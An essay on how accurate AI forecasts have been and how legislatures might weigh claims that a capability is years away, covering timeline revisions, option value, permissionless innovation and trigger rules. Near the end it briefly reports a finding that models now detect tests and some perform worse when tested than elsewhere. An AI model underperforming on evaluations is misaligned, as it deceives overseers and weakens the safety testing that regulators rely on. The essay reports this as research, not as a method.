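AI adoption has exceeded some forecasts and fallen short of others. More people have used and paid for AI than the superforecasters expected, but companies have replaced fewer workers with it than the boldest forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, both groups were also much too optimistic about a physical technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes removed, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

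### Why experts err in each direction

Todd found two mistakes behind his early forecasts, which underestimated the pace of AI progress. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. Second, he had been thinking in percentage points. If a model's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps gaining two points every six months, it will reach 12% two years later. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but it described the early stages better.

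Superforecasters probably also find AI hard to forecast because they rely on how often something has happened before. This habit is part of why they do well in world affairs, since in most years there is no coup and no other country acquires nuclear weapons. Many of the tournament's questions were like that, which is why the rule of predicting no change did so well. But no AI had ever won a gold medal at the Olympiad, so the same habit led them to give that outcome a very low probability.

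Researchers who knew the technology well were about 28 years off on the mathematics question. They may have made roughly the opposite mistake to Simon's. Simon thought that because a computer could do something hard, it would soon do easy things, whereas the researchers seem to have thought that something so hard for people must be hard for a computer. But proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, so a company can let a model try a problem millions of times and reward the attempts that work. It is harder to check whether a radiologist has explained a diagnosis well.

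Forecasts of when AI will take over a job tend to be too early because forecasters focus on the job's most visible task. Employers also have to rearrange the work, train people and decide who is liable for mistakes, and a cheaper service may attract more customers, but benchmarks don't measure any of these factors.

AI developers also see their own work changing first. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their own job AI could take on by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff put it at 80% or more, but only 5% of American workers did. The staff may know more, because they use models that nobody outside the company can, but programming is also one of the easiest kinds of work for AI to learn. Like the executives who promised driverless cars, they also work for a company that benefits if people believe them.

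### Timelines at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts and revises them in public. In April 2025 it described, in a scenario called *AI 2027*, how AI might automate its own development by the end of 2027. It has changed its mind several times since:

- In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
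- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
- In the spring Kokotajlo moved his own median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".
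- Twelve weeks later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. By this they mean AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers in the world. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

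Lifland and colleagues made the November change mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, and they could not say confidently where the model had gone wrong.

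One measurement is limited evidence for that conclusion. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that scores on a combined index of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, barely a change, to 2.9. METR described its figure for AI's share of the speed-up, about 80%, as a guess, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The published version also left out the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause.

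Other forecasters also moved toward earlier dates. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the move toward earlier dates but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were only now catching up with what the AI companies had been saying for months. He also warned that a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes more time.

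These forecasters are careful and have good access to the evidence, yet their predicted dates have moved by years, in both directions, within a single year. The dates could easily move back. But almost none of the forecasters who follow the subject this closely now say that AI that automates research is decades away, which is what most private-sector experts told the White House about human-level AI in 2016.

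### Which forecast a regulator needs

Which forecasts a regulator needs depends on how many people have to use the technology before it does harm. Mass unemployment would require thousands of employers to reorganise their work, so a labour ministry needs forecasts of adoption, and the boldest of those have often been too early. But a single person with a capable model can attack a hospital's computers or make a fake nude picture. For harms like these, a regulator needs to know when the technology will first be used outside a laboratory. Such harm can come years before most people or companies adopt the technology, as Uber's fatal self-driving crash did.

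A benchmark score is closer to what such a regulator needs, but an AI's ability to solve Olympiad problems does not put anyone in danger. The most useful forecasts are about dangerous tasks, and few of these exist. In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected it after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, matched the virologists when the institute had it tested. Answering questions about laboratory work is still far from making a virus, but most forecasts about the test itself were at least five years too late.

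Regulators also need to know how quickly an accurate statement about current AI capabilities goes out of date. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which he thinks was probably true at the time (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year later, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting competition. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a faster change. Its author, a METR researcher, published forecasts for the whole of 2026 on 14 January, and by the following month those about software already seemed to her much too conservative.

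## How much weight to give the claim

A legislature needs to know how likely a capability is to arrive before a law could be in force, so it can use a forecast that is wrong by several years.

### The risk of being late

Let *T* be the lead time, which nobody knows in advance, and let *L* be the law-making time. If a legislature starts work today, its law will be late with probability P(*T* < *L*). The expected time without rules is E[max(*L* − *T*, 0)], which counts that time as zero when the law comes first.

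The simplest assumption is that the capability, as long as it has not arrived, has the same chance of arriving every year. If there is an even chance that it arrives within *h* years, then:

- P(*T* < *L*) = 1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*)
- E[max(*L* − *T*, 0)] = *L* − 1.44 × *h* × P(*T* < *L*)

Suppose officials say that a capability is about ten years away, and that a law takes five years to become enforceable. (The EU took a little over five years to get from its first draft of the AI Act to enforceable duties on general-purpose models.) If ten years is the true median, a legislature that starts today has a 29% chance of being late, and the expected time without rules is 0.8 years. But AI capabilities have mostly arrived earlier than recent forecasts. If the true median is five years, the chance of being late rises to 50% and the expected time without rules to 1.4 years.

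Those are the figures for a legislature that does not wait at all. Deferral makes them worse:

| When the legislature starts | Median arrival in 10 years | Median arrival in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 29% chance of being late; 0.8 years without rules | 50%; 1.4 years |
| In five years, or on arrival if that is sooner | 50%; 2.0 years | 75%; 3.2 years |
| Only on arrival | Certain to be late; 5 years | Certain to be late; 5 years |

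The forecast doesn't change the bottom row. A legislature that waits for the capability to arrive will be five years late even if the officials predicted its arrival date exactly.

The chance of being late depends only on the ratio of *L* to *h*, so the speed of the legislature matters as much as the speed of the technology. With a median of ten years, a legislature that can finish a law in one year has a 7% chance of being late. At the CCW, where twelve years of talks did not produce an agreement to negotiate a treaty, the chance would be more than half.

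### Harm in the gap against a mistaken rule

In this example, starting today instead of in five years shortens the expected time without rules by 1.2 years if the officials are right and by 1.8 years if their forecast is twice as long as it should be. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how much harm the technology would do without rules and how much harm a mistaken early rule would do.

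Suppose a rule written today has a 30% chance of being a mistake, and a mistaken rule costs $100 million a year for the three years the legislature takes to repair it. The expected cost is $90 million. To favor deferral, suppose also that a rule written after waiting is never mistaken. Starting today is then worthwhile if the harm without rules would exceed about $73 million a year on the officials' forecast, or about $50 million a year if that forecast is twice as long as it should be.

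The accuracy of the forecast therefore matters only if the harm is between $50 million and $73 million a year. Whichever forecast is right, the legislature should start now if the harm is above that range and wait if it is below. Hardly anyone can estimate the harm of a new technology that precisely, so arguing about how much damage a capability would do is often more useful than arguing about whether it is five or ten years away.

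A much more distant date does matter. If the median were fifty years away, the harm would have to exceed about $280 million a year to justify starting now. A feasibility claim therefore deserves substantial weight when the capability is remote and the claimant has good grounds for it, as the British academies did with self-replicating machines.

The model leaves out several things:

- It counts no harm before the capability arrives, although Rite Aid's cameras and Uber's test car hurt people because they worked badly.
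- It gives no warning. A legislature that notices a demonstration can start before anyone uses the technology.
- The yearly chance of arrival is unlikely to be constant. It rises if progress speeds up, as progress in AI has.
- Harm usually starts small and grows as more people use the technology, so the first year without rules may be the cheapest.
- The model assumes that the rule works.

It also leaves out the main benefit of waiting, which is that people may learn something in the meantime.

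### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have a precise account of that benefit, which goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can develop now, develop in a second period or leave wild. Development is permanent, and the owner learns at the start of the second period what each use is worth.

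For example, suppose developed land will be worth 6 in the second period, and wild land either 10 or 0 with equal probability. Wild land is worth only 5 on average, so an owner who has to decide today should develop and get 6. But an owner who waits can keep the land wild if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 8 on average. The difference of 2 is the option value, and waiting is better unless developing a period earlier brings in more than that.

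A law, like development, can have irreversible costs, because companies can't recover what they spend on complying if the legislature changes its mind. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analyses a policy with such costs for a pollutant whose future harm is uncertain. In his basic model, the government should wait until the harm is well above the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify acting. If the discount rate is 4% and the harm varies randomly by about 20% a year with no trend, his formula doubles the threshold. Permanent environmental damage is a reason to act sooner, but Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect.

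Definitions are also hard to change. In 1986 Congress let the police read emails without a warrant if a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and legislators thought anyone who left a message on a server for that long had abandoned it. People now keep emails for decades. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate did not pass the bill. If Congress had waited ten years to legislate, it would probably have written a better definition.

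### Thierer's defence of permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer makes the most developed political case for deferral in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, contrasts two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, inventors must show that a technology will do no harm before they may use it. Under permissionless innovation, they may go ahead unless somebody makes a compelling case that the technology will seriously harm society, and governments deal with most problems as they appear.

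Permissionless innovation is a more moderate position than its name suggests. According to *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate", and few want to abolish any laws. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies the same choice of defaults to AI.

Thierer's best argument is that the harms of precaution are hard to see. People hear about a crash involving a driverless car, but they can't identify those who died because a safer car came to market late. When he wrote, more than 30,000 people were dying on American roads each year, most in crashes involving driver error. People also use technologies in ways no regulator could have planned, and they learn a lot from small failures.

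He uses Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone company, to illustrate how asking permission can hurt a company. Its lawyers asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it. The commission agreed after 18 months, which is quick for a regulator, but by then Skype, which had gone ahead without asking, had a large lead. Free World Dialup eventually closed. The story comes from one of the company's lawyers, and Skype may have had other advantages, but a delay of that length can ruin a start-up.

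Legal uncertainty alone can discourage inventors. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. But deferring regulation does not remove this uncertainty, because without a rule, a company still has to guess what a court will decide after an accident.

Thierer lists the features of harm that can justify precaution: high probability, tangible injury, immediacy, irreversibility and catastrophic scale. He treats a distant or unclear timeline as a reason against precaution, so "not technically feasible yet", if true, counts in favour of waiting. But his list leaves it unclear whether precaution is justified when a harm is distant but also catastrophic and irreversible, which is how people who worry about advanced AI describe its risks.

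### What waiting makes harder to undo

Option value is a weaker argument for deferring regulation than it first appears. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the irreversible act is building on the land, so the lesson is to delay building. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, summarises their result as a stronger case for postponing irreversible development. For a new technology, the equivalent irreversible act may be releasing it. Option value favours whichever step is easier to reverse, which is sometimes passing a law.

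We therefore need to ask what each side could undo. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that "irreversible" is poorly defined, since any loss is permanent in the sense that nobody can change the past. A practical test is whether money and effort could restore roughly what people had before. Facebook could delete its face data, and California could suspend Cruise's permits. But nobody could recall the deepfake code once it was public, and no court can make people at a school forget a fake nude picture. Bad laws are usually closer to the reversible cases, although the email rule shows that they can last for decades.

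Waiting is also valuable only if people learn something useful while they wait. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis includes the opportunity to learn more as a condition for option value. Before a capability exists, governments can learn about when it is likely to arrive, but they learn little about its effects because nobody is using it. Most of the learning comes after release, when the harm comes too. That is a reason to release a technology gradually and in ways its makers can reverse, but hardly a reason to have no rules when they release it.

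The case for deferring regulation also depends on how quickly we learn. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a similar problem in climate policy, where waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon. AI seems closer to the second case, since its capabilities change within months and evidence about its risks takes much longer to collect.

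*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology whose risks society discovers over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. The result depends on how people learn about the risks, because if they learn mostly by using the technology, slowing its adoption also slows the discovery of its harms.

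A later law may also be harder to pass, as the Collingridge dilemma implies, because by then the companies selling the product can lobby against it. Thierer quotes a congressman, Jim Cooper, who complained that "the future has no lobbyists", meaning that established industries keep out new ones. That is often true, but new companies become established and hire lobbyists of their own. In 2016 Thierer defended Uber and Lyft as newcomers that taxi regulators were trying to stop. Four years later those companies and a few others spent about $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees.

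Precaution doesn't always suppress invention either. Todt and Lujan (2014) argue from actual cases that precautionary regulation tends to lead to new methods, products and processes. This doesn't refute Thierer, since the new products may be worse than the ones a rule prevented, but it means the harm from an early rule has to be estimated case by case.

### The dispute over evidence

Opponents of new AI laws now argue more often that there is too little evidence of harm than that the technology does not work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, published in January 2025, warned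 that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition puts more emphasis on how hard bad rules are to remove. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it makes no policy recommendations.

One of its findings is that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. Companies also have more capable models than the ones they let outsiders examine. So if a public model fails to do something dangerous in a test, that is weaker evidence than it was a few years ago that the capability does not exist.

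Casper and colleagues propose resolving the dilemma by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence.

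Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering the largest models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one of the 15, a government institute to study AI. Companies with no legal duty to record dangers have a reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit.

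Casper and colleagues were partly answering a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted "a high evidentiary standard" for risks before governments adopted policies that were hard to reverse. Casper's group complained that the article's proposals were vague and that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to AI companies.

In July 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a more detailed position and listed their company ties. They acknowledged that calls for evidence had sometimes served as an excuse for inaction, and wrote that governments should not stay idle while evidence was missing. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms afterwards, protect independent researchers from legal threats, and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

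The two groups are now fairly close. They differ mainly on how much governments should compel, since Casper and colleagues would allow them to require testing that Bommasani's group would encourage. Neither position justifies doing nothing until the evidence is complete.

Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of process rules. They describe the downside of registering too many models as some extra paperwork, which is fair for a short form. But the high-risk duties that the EU had to postpone in 2026 are largely process rules too. Casper and colleagues also answer the worry that collecting information now will lead to stricter laws later. They argue that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded legislators. This is a good answer, because there is little reason to keep a democracy from finding out what companies are doing.

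### Measures between a ban and nothing

A legislature that half believes a feasibility claim has options between regulating now and deferring. Four are particularly useful, and each improves a different part of the calculation above.

| Measure | Real example | What it improves | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rule | EU duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Developers whose models stay below the trigger avoid the duties | Somebody has to decide that the trigger has been met |
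| Reporting duty | Serious incidents under California's SB 53 | Governments get earlier warning | Companies may not look for problems or may describe them favourably |
| Expiry date | US security rules for chemical plants | A mistaken rule ends unless legislators renew it | A good rule can end too |
| Definition by function | Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 | The rule still applies when the technology changes | It can cover things nobody meant to ban |

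A trigger rule is a law passed now whose duties begin only when a stated capability or event occurs. It takes as long to adopt as any other law, so it is just as likely to be late, but it makes starting early much less burdensome. It also suits people who disagree about when the capability will arrive, because they only have to agree on what should happen if it does.

Under the EU's rule, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company may argue that its model is not dangerous, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. That power is important because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, companies can now make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which the threshold does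 not measure.

AI companies have adopted triggers of their own. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many with "if-then" commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. These commitments have led to stronger safeguards against biological weapons. But most are voluntary, and the company usually chooses the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result.

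The problem remains even when the government is in charge. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a pollutant from new cars once its head judges that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare. In December 2007, eight months after the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered greenhouse gases, the agency emailed the White House its conclusion that they endangered the public. White House officials refused to open the email, and the agency made no formal finding until December 2009, under the next president. A legislature can guard against this by giving the decision to an independent body, setting a deadline, and having the duties begin automatically if the body misses it.

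Reporting duties help with the trigger, since someone has to notice what is happening. They work best when the law specifies who must report, what counts as an incident and who receives the report. Much AI reporting still lacks common standards on these points. The EU already had a reporting duty when its legislators learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post. A regulator also needs the power to inspect and punish, as California needed when Cruise withheld information.

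Thierer recommends that every new technology law expire after 18 months to two years unless legislators renew it. That would have forced Congress to reconsider the email rule by 1988. But a legislature that needs several years to pass anything would have to start on the renewal before anyone knew how the rule was working. Good rules can also lapse by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the American programme that required security plans at high-risk chemical plants, but the programme ended days later because one senator objected to a quick vote. A longer period, perhaps five years, with a review that starts well before the end, seems more sensible for most laws.

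A government can also put an expiry date on a deferral, so that continuing it requires a new decision. But the government may keep extending it. In 1998, while the internet industry was young, Congress barred states for three years from introducing taxes on internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act def ines what it bans by function, much as the ban on blinding lasers did in arms control. Sellers of "legal highs" had been changing their molecules faster than Parliament could ban them, so the act covered any substance that affects a person's mental state by acting on the brain. Definitions this broad need exceptions, and people will test them in court. This one also described coffee and beer, so Parliament had to exempt food, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. In 2017 two prosecutions over laughing gas collapsed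 because it arguably counted as a medicine, but the Court of Appeal later rejected that argument.

### Questions for anyone who makes the claim

The answers to a few questions should reveal how much a particular feasibility claim is worth:

- What exactly can the technology not do, and could a version that works badly already hurt someone? If it could, the claim is about the wrong capability.
- By when might it arrive? "Not for many years" is too vague to plan around, and even a median date hides the early risk. If the median is ten years and the yearly chance is constant, there is a 10% chance that the capability arrives within about 18 months.
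- What would show that it had arrived, and who would check? A claimant who cannot name any such evidence may be relying on a definition that no machine will ever meet.
- Who gains from delay? A company with a product to sell deserves more scepticism than a scientist with no stake in the outcome. It is fair to ask who would gain from an early rule as well, since established firms sometimes want one to keep out competitors.
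- How long would a law take in this legislature, counting the time to write standards and hire inspectors? If the answer is longer than the claimant's own forecast, the claim is a reason to start now.

A claimant who answers all of these questions well should readily accept a narrow trigger rule, because it would impose no duties until the capability they consider distant arrives. If they still object, they probably have another reason, such as a fear that the definition will cover products they already sell. That may be a good reason, but it isn't about feasibility, and legislators should ask them to argue for it directly.
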